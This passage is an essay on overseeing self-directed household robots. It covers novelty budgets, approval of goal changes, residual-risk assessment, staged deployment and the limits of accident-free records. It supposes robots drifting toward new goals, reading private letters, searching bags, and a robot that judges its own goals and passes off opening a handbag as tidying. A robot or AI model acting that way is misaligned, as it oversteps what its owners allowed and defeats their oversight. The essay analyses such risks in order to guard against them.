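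A budget on novelty could stop the robot from changing faster than people can follow. One way to price a goal is by how surprising it is to a model of the robot's past behaviour:

cost = −log₂ *P*,

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the goal. A goal with a probability of one in eight costs 3, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 costs 10. With a daily budget of 600, the robot could practise 200 of the familiar goals or 60 of the strange ones, then would have to wait for a review before trying anything else.

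If the model updates every night, a goal that was strange yesterday uses little of the novelty budget today. The robot could move from carrying mugs to stacking wine glasses over several weeks without using much of the budget on any single step. Comparing every goal with the same fixed model would prevent this drift, but some later, more novel goals would always use more of the budget than earlier ones, so the robot would gradually slow down. The family could decide when to update the model, which would give them a regular chance to approve where the robot is heading. The budget does not prevent familiar harms, such as turning the stove on, because familiar goals use little of it.

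People could also approve changes of goal instead of each individual goal. A family could easily answer one request a week about whether the robot may start handling glass, enter another room or adopt a lasting objective. Yang's layered proposal similarly requires the owner's approval before an agent changes its founding mission. Someone must still define what counts as a change, and software outside the robot would have to enforce that definition, because a robot that classified its own goals might treat opening a handbag as tidying.

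### Making the remaining risk acceptable

None of these measures would prevent every failure, and van Lier and colleagues argue that nothing could. People disagree about who may choose a robot's values. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change over time and have exceptions that engineers may be unable to capture in full. Van Lier and colleagues also think that getting closer to full alignment is the wrong measure of success, because a very closely aligned robot may still learn something people find unacceptable.

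They compare the task to building a playground. Children will fall, so a good designer keeps the platforms low and the ground soft. For robots, they propose judging the residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after designers have taken the available precautions. They consider this risk acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision.

A limited risk has credible bounds on the harm the robot can do. People assessing it should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it might affect and how vulnerable they are, whether it can be reversed, what resources the robot has, and whether small risks add up. Whether the risk is justified also depends on who bears it and who had the power to accept it. A family might accept a robot that sometimes searches bags, but their acceptance wouldn't justify the risk to a guest who never agreed. The assessment must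 also stay open to revision because circumstances change, as when hotter summers make once-safe playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

Van Lier and colleagues don't want to rely on the robot's moral judgment. They point to how people live with animals, which don't share human values but are limited by their bodies, past learning and surroundings. A dog owner can't predict exactly what the dog will do, but knows it can't open a high cupboard. People could similarly learn what a one-armed robot can do and arrange the kitchen accordingly.

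They would introduce robots in four stages:

1. Engineers test the robot's abilities and make its appearance match them, for example by removing eyes that cannot see.
2. People who know the setting decide which role suits those abilities and what safeguards it needs.
3. The robot works in public settings, where people evaluate what it has learned.
4. Private households may then use it and adapt it to their needs.

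At each stage, people reassess the risk and can return to an earlier stage or stop. The idea comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who argues that societies should treat disruptive technologies as experiments and introduce them in small, well-documented steps.

Assessing a robot at each stage of deployment suits a system that keeps changing much better than certifying it once. But stages of deployment don't necessarily match stages of learning. A robot might behave well in a public canteen for a year and develop an interest in private letters only after it reaches a house with a study, so assessments should continue after it moves into private homes.

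### Harm that nobody can undo

Trial and error works when people can recover from the errors. The family can replace a cheap mug and revise its rules, but it can't replace an heirloom or make a letter private again. Van Lier and colleagues recognise this difficulty and state that catastrophic or irreversible harm isn't acceptable just because it's unlikely.

They presumably mean harm that is serious and permanent, because cooking also involves small losses that nobody can undo. But even a carefully designed playground leaves some chance of a fatal fall. People must therefore either tolerate very small risks of serious harm, despite the stated principle, or design the setting so that such harm is practically impossible.

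A record of good behaviour offers less reassurance than it might seem to. If a robot works for *n* days without a serious accident, and each day carries the same independent risk, people can be 95% confident that the daily risk is below roughly

3 / *n*.

After 1,000 days without an accident, the risk could still be 0.3% a day, or about one accident every 11 months. To show that the risk is below one in 100,000 days, a company would need about 300,000 days without an accident, for example from 1,000 robots over 300 days. This calculation assumes that the robots are alike and don't change. But an autotelic robot changes as it learns, so its oldest records may not reflect its current behavior, and robots that learn separately may develop different goals.

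Protection against serious permanent harm therefore has to come mainly from limits on the robot's actions set before the trial begins, such as a locked cabinet for the heirloom. These limits don't require predicting the robot's goals, but whether they work depends on its abilities. A lock that stops the robot today may not stop it after a year of practice with drawers and keys, so the family would need to retest the barriers as its skills grow, preferably with the cabinet empty.
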